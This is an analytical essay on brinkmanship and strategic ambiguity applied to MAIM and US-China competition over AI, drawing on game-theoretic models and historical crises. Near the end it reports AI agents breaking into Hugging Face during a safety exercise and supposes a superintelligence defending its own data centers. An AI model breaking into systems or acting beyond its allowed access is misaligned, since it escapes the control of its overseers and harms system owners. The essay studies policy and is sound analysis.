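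The threatener doesn't know whom it faces. It sees a 40 percent chance that the rival has these payoffs and a 60 percent chance that the rival will go on whatever the risk. If it does nothing, it loses 100 in both cases. If it makes the threat, it loses nothing in the first case and 100 + 1,000r in the second. The threat is worth making when

0.6(100 + 1,000r) < 100,

which means r must be below 6.7 percent.

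If the threat creates a 4 percent risk of war when the rival goes on, the threatener's expected loss is 84, compared with 100 if it keeps quiet, and the overall chance of war is 2.4 percent. At 2 percent, both kinds of rival go on, so the threatener risks war without stopping either. At 10 percent, the threat stops no more rivals than at 4 percent, but the expected loss rises to 120. If the threatener promised certain war and kept its word, the expected loss would be 660. It does best with a risk just above 3.3 percent. If it sees less than a 25 percent chance of facing a rival that will yield, any risk high enough to make such a rival yield leaves the threatener worse off than keeping quiet.

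Schelling derived the two limits in general form:

1/(1 + X) < r < (1 − P)/(PY).

P is the chance that the threat fails no matter how large it is. X is the rival's loss in a war divided by its gain from going on. Y is how much worse war is for the threatener than letting the rival succeed, divided by what the threatener would gain by stopping the rival. In his version, war replaces the other outcomes rather than adding to them, so here X is 30, Y is 9, and the limits become 3.2 and 7.4 percent.

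The example works because the rival would lose three times as much in a war as the threatener would. If both sides would lose 1,000, the rival stops only when r exceeds 10 percent, and the threat is worth making only if the threatener thinks the rival is more likely than not to yield. The United States and China could each destroy the other's largest cities, so neither can assume that the other has much more to lose.

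The danger also takes time to stop once it has started. In Schelling's example, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who floors the accelerator and demands that the hitchhiker throw the gun out of the window. The car may crash before the hitchhiker understands. If making the threat exposes both sides to an extra risk, half as large as r, before the rival can respond, the threatener's upper limit falls from 6.7 to about 3.6 percent, barely above the 3.3 percent needed to move the rival. This problem is worse with AI projects, because a threatener that needs six weeks to learn that a laboratory has crossed a line may need as long to learn that it has stopped.

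The threatener also might not take the risk once the rival had refused to stop. At 4 percent, it would lose 40 by taking the risk, and in the usual example it would lose only 25 by backing down. A threat to do something that only created danger would therefore not be believable. A threat of sabotage that also removed half of the harm would be believable if the operation's other losses came to no more than 35. The strike condition would then be met, because the harm removed (50) plus the loss avoided by not backing down (25) would at least equal the loss from the risk (40) plus those other losses (up to 35).

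The rival would count the same 4 percent risk as 120 units of added damage. In the original example, where the threatener had a 60 percent chance of detecting the project, deterring the rival took 100 units. Shared risk can thus supply the extra damage that pure denial lacks, at an expected loss the threatener may be willing to accept.

### Powell's models

In the political scientist Robert Powell's game-theoretic models of brinkmanship, a state's resolve is roughly the largest risk of disaster it would accept to avoid giving way. In the example above, that limit is 3.3 percent for the rival and 10 percent for the threatener, since a 10 percent risk of losing 1,000 is as bad as a certain loss of 100. If each side knew the other's limit, the less resolved side would give way at once and there would be no crisis.

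Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988) models two states that bargain in turn, each uncertain of the other's resolve. The more resolved state can lose, because it may back down first in the mistaken belief that its opponent would accept an even greater risk. Greater resolve can even make a state less likely to win, and reducing misperception may destabilize a crisis. Better intelligence about a rival's resolve therefore might not calm a confrontation over AI, although fewer false alarms about the rival's laboratories would help.

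Military strength hardly matters in the standard models of brinkmanship. Powell gave it a role in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), where a state that uses more force gains military power but also raises the risk of disaster. The challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have greater resolve. If extra force raises the risk sharply, violent conflicts become less likely and small ones more likely. Between nuclear powers competing over AI, this would mean a lot of minor sabotage and few air strikes.

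In Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (2025), the risk of an accidental nuclear exchange grows with the length of the fighting. If the chance is 1 percent each week, a conflict that would otherwise last five weeks on average carries a risk of about 5 percent, and one that would last two weeks carries a risk of about 2 percent. States therefore have a reason to end a conflict quickly, sometimes by using more force. Schram suggests this may help explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian revolution of 1956 so decisively. By the same reasoning, a state worried about accidents might skip the lower steps of an escalation ladder and hit all of a rival's main data centers at once.

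Schram also finds that nuclear risk can weaken a defender's threat, because it makes fighting worse for the defender too. The defender may then need stronger conventional forces to show that it would fight.

### Cuba, October 1962

President Kennedy learned on October 16, 1962 that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He considered bombing them, but the Air Force couldn't promise to destroy them all. On October 22 he announced a naval blockade. The blockade couldn't remove the missiles already on the island, but it brought American and Soviet ships close together while American nuclear forces went on high alert.

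On October 27, both leaders began to lose control of events. A Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's permission and killed the pilot. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace near Alaska, and fighters took off to intercept it. American destroyers dropped small charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, and its captain reportedly considered firing a nuclear torpedo. The next day Khrushchev agreed to take the missiles home.

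This is close to what Schelling had described two years earlier, except that in his model the threatener chooses r. A government that means to create a 4 percent risk of war may actually create a 30 percent risk. Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen recalled that the president put the odds of war at between one in three and even, and Kennedy surely didn't set out to run a risk that large. He also didn't know about the nuclear torpedo.

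The chance of war also depends partly on the leaders, so two presidents could order the same blockade and run different risks. Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), argue that chance becomes leverage through individual differences in risk tolerance, self-control and resilience.

The Cuban missile crisis is an imperfect test of brinkmanship. The United States was far stronger around Cuba and was preparing to invade. On October 27 Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador that Washington needed an answer by the next day, so Khrushchev may have feared a deliberate attack more than an accident. President Kennedy also made concessions, promising not to invade Cuba and secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) accordingly models the crisis as a game of chicken that unfolds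 over time, in which both leaders practice brinkmanship.

*Threading the Needle* (2025) argues instead that to coerce a nuclear power, a state needs a limited conventional option that can succeed militarily without escalating further than the state wants. The AI equivalent would be a cyberattack that reliably stopped a training run and provoked little retaliation. The rival would give way because the attack worked, and the risk of war would be a drawback instead of the source of pressure. But a rival that expects to lose only its project may as well try, which is the problem with denial described earlier.

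The Soviet withdrawal was also easy to check. Ships carried the missiles home on deck, where American planes photographed them. A laboratory that stopped its automated research would have nothing similar to show, and its servers would still be running.

### The statistical dispute

Political scientists disagree about whether nuclear weapons help states win crises. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied about 200 compellent threats since 1918 and found that threats by nuclear states succeeded no more often than threats by other states. *Standoffs*, a chapter in their later book, argues that nuclear weapons "fall short as instruments of coercion". They are of little use for conquest, so a state usually can't use them to take what its opponent refuses to give up.

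Matthew Kroenig reached a more favorable conclusion in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). He studied 20 crises between nuclear states and found that the side with more warheads was much more likely to get what it wanted. He argues that this side can run greater risks because it would suffer less in a nuclear war, like the threatener who stands to lose 1,000 when its rival stands to lose 3,000.

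The two findings could both be true, because Sechser and Fuhrmann compared nuclear states with all others, while Kroenig compared nuclear states with each other. But Kroenig's evidence is thin. He counted pairs of opponents separately, so his 20 crises produced 52 observations, many of which describe the same events. The state with more warheads often also had the larger economy and army. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) lists selection effects among the general problems with such research. A government that expects to lose a crisis tends to avoid it, so the record leaves out some of the most successful threats.

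If Kroenig is right, the United States would have an advantage over China in a confrontation over AI because it has several times as many warheads. Sechser and Fuhrmann's finding suggests that a nuclear arsenal would be more useful for protecting a country's own laboratories than for forcing another country to close its laboratories. Their finding is safer to rely on because their sample is larger and a demand to stop an AI project already under way is a compellent threat.

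### Sabotage as a source of risk

MAIM's supporters describe sabotage as a way to disable a project, but MAIM's escalation ladder can also be read as a threat that leaves something to chance. Hendrycks and Khoja want each intervention to show a willingness to go further. Schelling described NATO's forces in Europe as a graduated series of tripwires, each more likely than the last to set off a general war. MAIM's ladder, which runs from corrupting training data to missile strikes, has a similar form.

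The lower steps of escalation, such as covert cyberattacks, are unlikely to start a war, so the rival has little to fear beyond the damage itself. Air strikes on a nuclear power carry a high risk of war, perhaps higher than the threatening state will accept. Brinkmanship requires steps with a risk between these two, but nobody knows how a nuclear power would respond to, for example, a cyberattack that cut off electricity to its largest data center.

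A threat that raises the risk of war also needs time to work. Schelling considered a danger that adds a 1 percent risk of disaster for every week the opponent fails to comply. The rival in the example stops if it has four weeks of work left, when the total risk is 3.9 percent, but goes on if it has three weeks left, when the total is 3.0 percent. The same pressure therefore weakens as the project nears completion, unless the threatener escalates faster. The threatener can do that if an intelligence recursion takes a year, but if the recursion takes a month, the threatener may have to start near the top of the escalation ladder.

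A rival that fears losing the race will also accept more risk. If holding back would leave it 100 units worse off, it has 200 at stake and stops only when r exceeds 6.7 percent. That is the most the threatener will accept, which leaves no workable range. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that a state that thinks it is losing, rightly or wrongly, may see an existential threat and respond in extreme ways. Under MAIM, that state is often the threatener. If the threatener's loss from the project also doubles to 200, it accepts a risk of up to 13.3 percent. This restores a workable range, but the smallest risk that will stop the rival is twice as large as before.

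In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also argue that racing makes preventive war and a loss of control more likely, even for the state that is ahead. They think the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma leaves out much of this danger. In that dilemma, a state scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if nobody races, 2 if both do and 0 if only the other does, so racing is better whatever the other state chooses.

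Suppose both governments in the original example see a 2 percent chance that the project will escape control and do each of them as much harm as a war. The rival's expected gain falls from 100 to 40, so a 1.3 percent risk of war is enough to deter it. The threatener now expects to lose 120 from the project and accepts a risk of war of up to 8 percent. A shared fear of losing control therefore makes both brinkmanship and a negotiated limit easier. If only the threatener has this fear, deterring the rival still takes a 3.3 percent risk. If the threat then fails, the risk of war adds to the risk from the project, and a rival under attack is likely to spend less time on safety.

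### A hair trigger

In March 2025 Rehman and colleagues warned that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Because it would be hard to tell when a rival's project had become critically dangerous, each side would watch the other with near paranoia and could easily misread what it saw. Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction. The Cold War balance held because neither superpower could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the normal response to a dangerous project.

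Schelling described how such fears can feed on each other. A man goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. The comparison only partly fits data centers, because shooting the burglar stops him from shooting back, while bombing a rival's data centers leaves its missiles and most of its cyberweapons intact. Fear of an attack on one's own data centers is therefore not by itself a reason to attack first. The more serious pressure to strike early is that a state that reaches superintelligence may be able to block any later attack. A government that suspects its rival is a few weeks away has a reason to strike before it is sure, and the rival has a reason to hurry.

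Hendrycks and Khoja answer this warning as they answered Arnold's, by blaming the race itself. They call the alternative to MAIM "unstructured preemption", in which states attack without agreed steps or warnings. This reply is persuasive if governments would otherwise attack, but Mazarr doubts that they would, at least for now. He says most reports on Chinese officials' views describe a gradual competition with no approaching moment of strategic defeat. If he is right, openly threatening sabotage could introduce a danger that neither government currently sees.

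The reply is stronger for states that are far behind. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Such a country has few frontier data centers to lose in a retaliatory strike, and Russia's thousands of nuclear warheads let it raise the risk for everyone else.

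## Deliberate ambiguity about where the line lies

A government that raises the risk of war can still say exactly what it wants its rival to stop doing. It can also keep the threat itself vague on purpose, which strategists call strategic ambiguity. The rival may not know where the red line lies, how the government would respond to a crossing, or whether it would respond at all.

A threat can leave unclear what would trigger a response, what the response would be, or whether there would be one at all. NATO's members have drawn a fairly clear line at an armed attack on any of them, but they leave the response open. American officials have hinted at nuclear retaliation for a cyberattack without saying how destructive the attack would have to be. American presidents have mostly declined to say whether they would fight over Taiwan. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a rival would face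 all three uncertainties at once.

Uncertainty about how severe the response would be does little to weaken the threat. If a rival thinks it is equally likely to lose 2 or 10 units from a strike, it will plan on losing about 6. Uncertainty about whether the threatener would act weakens the threat directly, because it lowers s, the chance of a strike. Uncertainty about where the line lies can either strengthen or weaken the threat.

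### Vagueness that nobody can remove

A president's ambiguity about her red line is deliberate if she has decided where the line lies but keeps it secret. For example, she might have privately decided to forbid foreign laboratories to run more than 10,000 AI agents on research without supervision, a line she could announce tomorrow. If she has decided only to forbid "dangerous AI", she has no secret to reveal, because nobody, including her, knows what would cross that line.

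AI thresholds are usually vague even to the people who set them, because computing power, test scores and the share of automated research are only rough measures of danger. A president who knows where her line is can order a strike as soon as she learns that a rival has crossed it. If her officials know only that the danger begins somewhere within a range, they will probably want to be sure before they start a war, and will wait until the rival is near the top of it. A rival that expects them to wait can go almost that far with little fear of a strike.

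### How far will the rival go?

Suppose a rival's AI program can advance up to 14 steps, each worth 1 unit to the rival. A strike would set the rival back M units in total without stopping the program. The rival decides beforehand how far to go. If it knows the line is at step 10, it can stop there and keep 10 units, or take all 14 steps, be struck, and end up with 14 − M. It stops at 10 if M is more than 4.

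Now suppose the line may lie anywhere from 6 to 14 with equal chance, so that its average position is still 10. Each step past 6 gains the rival 1 unit but adds one-eighth to the chance of a strike, an expected loss of M/8. Every step past 6 is therefore worth taking if M is less than 8, and none is if M is more than 8.

| Cost of a strike to the rival (M) | Line known to be at 10 | Line anywhere from 6 to 14 |
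|---|---|---|
| 3 | Goes to 14 | Goes to 14 |
| 6 | Stops at 10 | Goes to 14 |
| 10 | Stops at 10 | Stops at 6 |

Ambiguity makes a threat more effective when the penalty, M, is heavy and less effective when it is light, because a known line puts the whole penalty on a single step while an uncertain one spreads it over eight. When M is 10, ambiguity stops the rival four steps earlier than a clear line would. When M is 6, ambiguity doesn't stop the rival at all, since stopping at step 6 would leave it with a payoff of 6, while going to step 14 leaves it with 8 even though a strike is then certain.

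### Relaxing the assumptions

The example assumes that the threatener detects every crossing and always strikes. If it detects only 60 percent of crossings, a strike that inflicts a loss of 10 (M = 10) amounts to an average loss of 6. The rival then responds as it would to a light threat, respecting a known line but ignoring an uncertain one. With the same M, a known line deters the rival if more than 40 percent of crossings lead to a strike. An uncertain line requires more than 80 percent, and few threats against an AI laboratory would be that reliable.

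The rival in the example also cares only about its average payoff. A more cautious rival would behave the same way if every crossing brought a strike, because it would be choosing between two certain results, 6 and 14 − M. Caution can change its choice when a strike is uncertain. With detection at 60 percent and M at 10, going all the way gives the rival a 40 percent chance of 14 and a 60 percent chance of 4. The average of 8 is better than a certain 6, but a rival that minds losing a unit three times as much as it enjoys gaining one will stop at 6.

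A desperate rival is harder to restrain. Suppose it considers anything less than 10 a defeat. If it knows the line is at 10, it can stop there safely. If it is unsure where the line is, and every crossing brings a strike that inflicts a loss of 10, it will still go to 10 and accept an even chance of being hit. A government that expects to lose the AI race might think this way.

Ambiguity works better if a strike also ends the program. A rival that has safely reached step x has a 1 in 14 − x chance of crossing the line on its next step, and it stops when that chance times M reaches 1. If M is 6, it stops at step 8, two steps earlier than with a known line at 10. But the threatener has a 25 percent chance of having to carry out the strike, because the line may lie between 6 and 8. A real attack on data centers would probably delay the program without ending it, so the rival's behavior would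 fall between the two versions.

### The case for ambiguity

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not require exact red lines set in advance, and their main example is cyberattack. American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Rivals seem unwilling to test where that threshold lies, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid.

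The example fits the arithmetic above because a nuclear strike is about as severe as a threat can be. It is weaker evidence about milder threats. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese government hackers had broken into the networks of energy, water and transport companies, apparently to be able to disrupt those companies in a war. Some of the intrusions had lasted at least five years. The hackers stayed well short of an attack that might bring nuclear retaliation, but they weren't deterred from preparing one.

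Wildeford and Delaney use the same American threat as an argument against MAIM. They take the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, an official statement of nuclear policy, to mean that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. The review referred to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on infrastructure, and left open what would count. Chinese leaders would have to wonder whether disabling a large AI data center would count, so the ambiguity that protects the power grid may also deter sabotage of AI projects.

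Hendrycks and Khoja's other example is law. Legislators often use terms such as "reasonable" without defining them, and people still adjust their behavior. Tax law is unusual in avoiding such terms, and Hendrycks and Khoja consider it particularly fragile, presumably because taxpayers can look for gaps in exact rules. The example is a good argument that a line can deter without being numerical. But a driver who wonders what counts as reasonable care can look at thousands of earlier cases, and a judge will settle new disputes. There are no earlier cases of a state bombing an AI project for training a model, and no court would decide whether a strike was justified.

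They also accept that a red line can be too vague. They think a threat to sabotage any project that reaches "AGI" would do little to shape a rival's expectations, because the word has too little definite meaning. They would start with a looser line and refine it through talks.

Delaney, who argues both sides, gives an example from NATO. Nobody can say exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before an ally shot it down, yet Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that intrusions would always go unpunished. This compares an ambiguous threat with no threat, but a government deciding how clear to be is choosing between an ambiguous threat and a clear one. In September 2025 about twenty Russian drones entered Poland, and allied aircraft shot some of them down. Nine days later three Russian fighters spent about 12 minutes in Estonian airspace and left unharmed. Losing a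 few drones matters little to Russia, so an unclear line gives it little reason to keep them away.

### The case against

A clearly communicated line is one of MIRI's seven conditions for deterrence. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's assessment of MAIM, adds that deep uncertainty may make governments cautious about gambling with unknown risks, or it may make them assume the worst and strike first.

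Abecassis has also watched tabletop exercises simulating such conflicts. Players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both sides kept advancing, though more slowly, and he had not seen espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stop AI development in any game. He warns that the sample is small, and players risk nothing real. Still, the games resemble the case in which M is 6, where a strike hurts but not enough to make an uncertain line effective.

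Wildeford and Delaney object that an unclear line invites salami tactics. In principle, an uncertain line should discourage them better than a known one, because every safe step leaves fewer places where the line could be. If the line is equally likely to lie anywhere from 6 to 14, the chance that the next step crosses it rises from one in eight at 6 to one in four at 10, and to certainty at 13.

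But the rival may instead take the silence as a sign that the threatener has no line and would never strike. Suppose it starts with a 50 percent suspicion that this is so. The first step past 6 then carries only about a 6 percent risk of a strike. If the rival reaches step 10 unharmed, its suspicion grows to 67 percent, and the next step carries a risk of about 8 percent. Even the last step carries only an 11 percent risk. When M is 10, the first step brings the rival an expected loss of about 0.6 units and a gain of 1, so it continues past step 6, where the threat should have stopped it.

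Ambiguity about where the line lies works only if the rival is nearly sure that a line exists. If a government is also vague about whether it has one, as governments have been about AI, each uneventful month gives the rival more reason to think the government probably won't act.

### States that hide their own weapons

Game theorists have also studied ambiguity on the other side, where a state hides whether it has weapons. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) model a big power facing a small one that may have built weapons of mass destruction and can refuse inspections. The big power's leader may be a hawk who attacks regardless, a dove who never attacks, or an opportunist who attacks only if the small power is probably unarmed.

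A small power tries to build weapons to scare off opportunists if everyone can see whether it is armed, but if nobody can see, doubt gives it some of the same protection even when it is unarmed. Saddam Hussein seems to have relied on this doubt. Baliga and Sjöström recount that he told his inner circle Iraq had no such weapons but refused to remove the doubt because he thought doing so would embolden his enemies.

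A hypothetical example shows why hiding weapons can reduce the demand for them. Suppose a small power loses 30 if it is attacked while unarmed and 20 if it is attacked while armed. Half of the leaders it might face would attack if they knew it was unarmed, and a tenth would attack if they knew it was armed. When everyone can see its weapons, they cut its expected loss from 15 to 2, so they are worth building if they cost less than 13. Secret weapons deter nobody, so the chance of an attack is the same with or without them. If that chance is 40 percent, the weapons reduce the expected loss by only 4.

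In the model, when weapons are expensive enough, every kind of leader in the big power is better off without inspections, because the small power is then less likely to arm. When weapons are cheap, the small power may arm anyway, and some opportunists prefer inspections because without them they would sometimes attack an armed state by mistake. A tough demand that triggers inspections always makes arming more likely there. This is a warning for MAIM, whose proponents want to use threats to win inspections. A country with a weak AI program might fear that inspections would reveal its weakness to its enemies, and build something more dangerous before the inspectors arrived.

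The model doesn't show that a state making threats should be vague about its red line, because the big power in it has no line and the inspectors never make mistakes. The weapons in it also deter an attack once the small power has them, whereas an unfinished AI project may provoke one. Wildeford and Delaney mention that the United States could reject MAIM and deliberately make the state of its AI development hard to judge. That uncertainty might restrain Chinese leaders if they suspected that an American superintelligence was already defending its own data centers, but it might persuade them to attack at once if they suspected that the superintelligence was a month from completion.

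In *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, Hummel (2015) studies a state facing one adversary that would attack if the state were weak and another that would attack preemptively if it were becoming strong. Whether the state should hide its strength depends on how hawkish the adversaries are and how good their intelligence is. A middle power with a growing AI program could be in that position, and better foreign spying would make concealment less useful.

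### The warning to Iraq, January 1991

On January 9, 1991, a week before the Gulf War began, Secretary of State James Baker met Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva. He brought a letter from President George H. W. Bush threatening "a terrible price" for chemical or biological attacks, terrorism or the destruction of Kuwait's oil fields. Aziz read it and refused to take it to Saddam Hussein. Baker told him that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, the American people would demand revenge and the United States had the means to take it. The war's aim, he said, would then expand from freeing Kuwait to removing Iraq's government.

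The lines were reasonably clear, but the threatened response was deliberately vague. Bush had already decided not to use nuclear weapons, but Baker wrote in his memoirs that he had meant to leave the impression that the United States might.

Iraq didn't use chemical or biological weapons in the war. In 1995 Aziz told the head of the UN weapons inspectors, Rolf Ekéus, that his government had held back because it understood the warning as a nuclear threat. Many officials and writers have since cited this as proof that ambiguity about the response works.

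Aziz's account isn't very reliable. Fear of nuclear weapons was a more dignified explanation than most of the others, and Ekéus was investigating the weapons that Aziz's government was still hiding. After his capture in 2003, Saddam gave American interrogators a different reason, that using such weapons would have discredited Iraq's supporters, but he also had an interest in looking reasonable. In a recording from January 1991, he ordered officials to have chemical and biological warheads ready in case he needed them. That suggests he was saving them for a threat to his own survival, which didn't arise because the coalition never marched on Baghdad.

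Baker's threat to remove the government could explain Iraq's restraint just as well, and it was far easier to believe than the threat of a nuclear strike. Military problems may also have contributed, since bombing had cut Iraqi commanders off from their troops and the ground war lasted only 100 hours.

The same letter did not stop Iraq from burning the oil wells, or its agents from attempting to bomb American targets in Southeast Asia during the war. Bush had attached one vague penalty to three very different acts. The Iraqis could reasonably guess that he might do something terrible if they used nerve gas, but would do little more than he was already doing if they burned the wells. If a government threatened "consequences" for a list of AI activities, its rival would probably take the threat seriously only for the worst of them.

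Bush also benefited from a clear line, because everyone would have known within hours if Iraq had gassed coalition troops. A leader making a similar threat over AI could be just as vague about the response, but would still need to tie the threat to an event as unmistakable as a gas attack.

### Taiwan

The United States ended its defense treaty with Taiwan in 1980. Under the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, it supplies the island with defensive arms and regards any attempt to settle its future by force as a matter "of grave concern". The act leaves open whether American forces would fight. In November 1995 Chinese officers put that question to Joseph Nye, an assistant secretary of defense. He answered that neither he nor they could know, because it would depend on the circumstances. When China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan the following March, President Clinton sent two aircraft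 carrier groups.

The US policy of strategic ambiguity is meant to make Beijing fear that the United States would defend Taiwan, and to keep Taipei from counting on it. *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* models this formally. In the model, China attacks if the United States promises to stay out, and Taiwan spends less on its own defense if the United States promises protection. Deterrence is strongest when neither government can estimate the probability of American intervention, because China then acts as though the United States would intervene and Taiwan acts as though it would not.

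That argument depends on having a partner to restrain. If Taiwan's behavior weren't a concern, a firm promise would deter China at least as well as an ambiguous one. A state that threatens a rival's AI laboratory usually has no such partner, so the best argument for ambiguity over Taiwan mostly doesn't apply. It might apply if Washington promised to protect data centers in an allied country, because that country's government could then let companies run riskier projects there.

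The line is also clearer than the policy's reputation suggests. MIRI says the implicit red line is the start of a large-scale attack, and an invasion fleet would be visible for weeks. It is much harder to tell whether smaller moves, such as a partial blockade or the seizure of an outlying island, would cross the line, and China often makes small moves. Its military aircraft made about 380 flights into Taiwan's air defense zone in 2020 and more than 3,000 in 2024.

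The fact that China hasn't invaded Taiwan doesn't prove that ambiguity deterred it. For most of the period China lacked the ships to land a large army, and an invasion would have wrecked its trade whatever the United States did. Joe Biden said four times as president that American forces would defend Taiwan, and his staff said each time that the policy hadn't changed. Chinese military flights near Taiwan kept increasing despite this more explicit threat, so ambiguity can't explain all of them.

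### Clear in private, vague in public

A government can tell its rival privately where the line is without announcing it. This spares the rival from having to back down in public, lets the government adjust the line later, and leaves it less exposed to the commitment trap. President Trump claimed to have such an arrangement over Taiwan. He told CBS in November 2025 that Xi Jinping understood what would happen if China attacked, but he wouldn't say what that was.

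In the worked example, a private message is most useful to a state with a light threat. If M is 6, telling the rival that the line is at 10 makes it stop at 10 instead of 14. If M is 10, the threatener does better by saying nothing, because uncertainty already keeps the rival at 6.

The rival also has to believe the message. A threatener whose real line is at 10 would like its rival to stop at 6, so it has a reason to say 6. The rival knows this and may go to 7 to test the claim. If the threatener doesn't respond, the rival will take the next message less seriously. The rival may still believe a message if sending it was risky for the threatener, as in Trager's model.

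A government can't use private talks to communicate a red line it hasn't worked out. But two governments could use them to agree on what to measure and how to test it, which would reduce the vagueness that neither can remove alone.

### The American-Chinese channel

The first high-level American-Chinese talks on the dangers of AI took place in Woodside, California, in 2023. They led to a meeting in Switzerland the next year, where the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser at the time of the talks, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". A Chinese official who thinks that way would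 see a privately stated red line as another attempt to hold China back. The two governments did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

Talks resumed in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed American and Chinese officials with its ability to break into computer systems. On September 25, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' statements. They are nearly identical, except that the Chinese one uses the term "AI". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the dialogue's name doesn't mean the two sides have agreed on what a superintelligence is.

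The channel is for reporting accidents, and neither statement mentions red lines, but it could still help a government interpret an attack. In July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. If agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese data center the same way, Beijing might mistake the break-in for the start of an American sabotage campaign, and a quick call from Washington could prevent a response in kind. But Washington could also claim an accident after real sabotage, so Beijing would want evidence.

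Before the channel can work, both governments need to decide what to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology consultant Paul Triolo said that each would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought an AI agent's unauthorized access to computers in either country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Both events are observable, which makes them easier to agree on than the start of an intelligence recursion.

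On November 10 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Shared tests would support red lines more than the incident channel would, because a private warning could then refer to a result that both governments knew how to measure.

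Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a brief item from a news aggregator, reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without giving a specific definition. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying they agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI act on its own in major military actions. Three days before the meeting, the United States had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. Neither government appears to have announced that the incident channel is working.

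The Chinese and American militaries have older channels. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that their working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on November 2 and 3. Such groups keep officials in touch, but either side can still refuse a call during a crisis. On February 4, 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defense ministers, and China declined.
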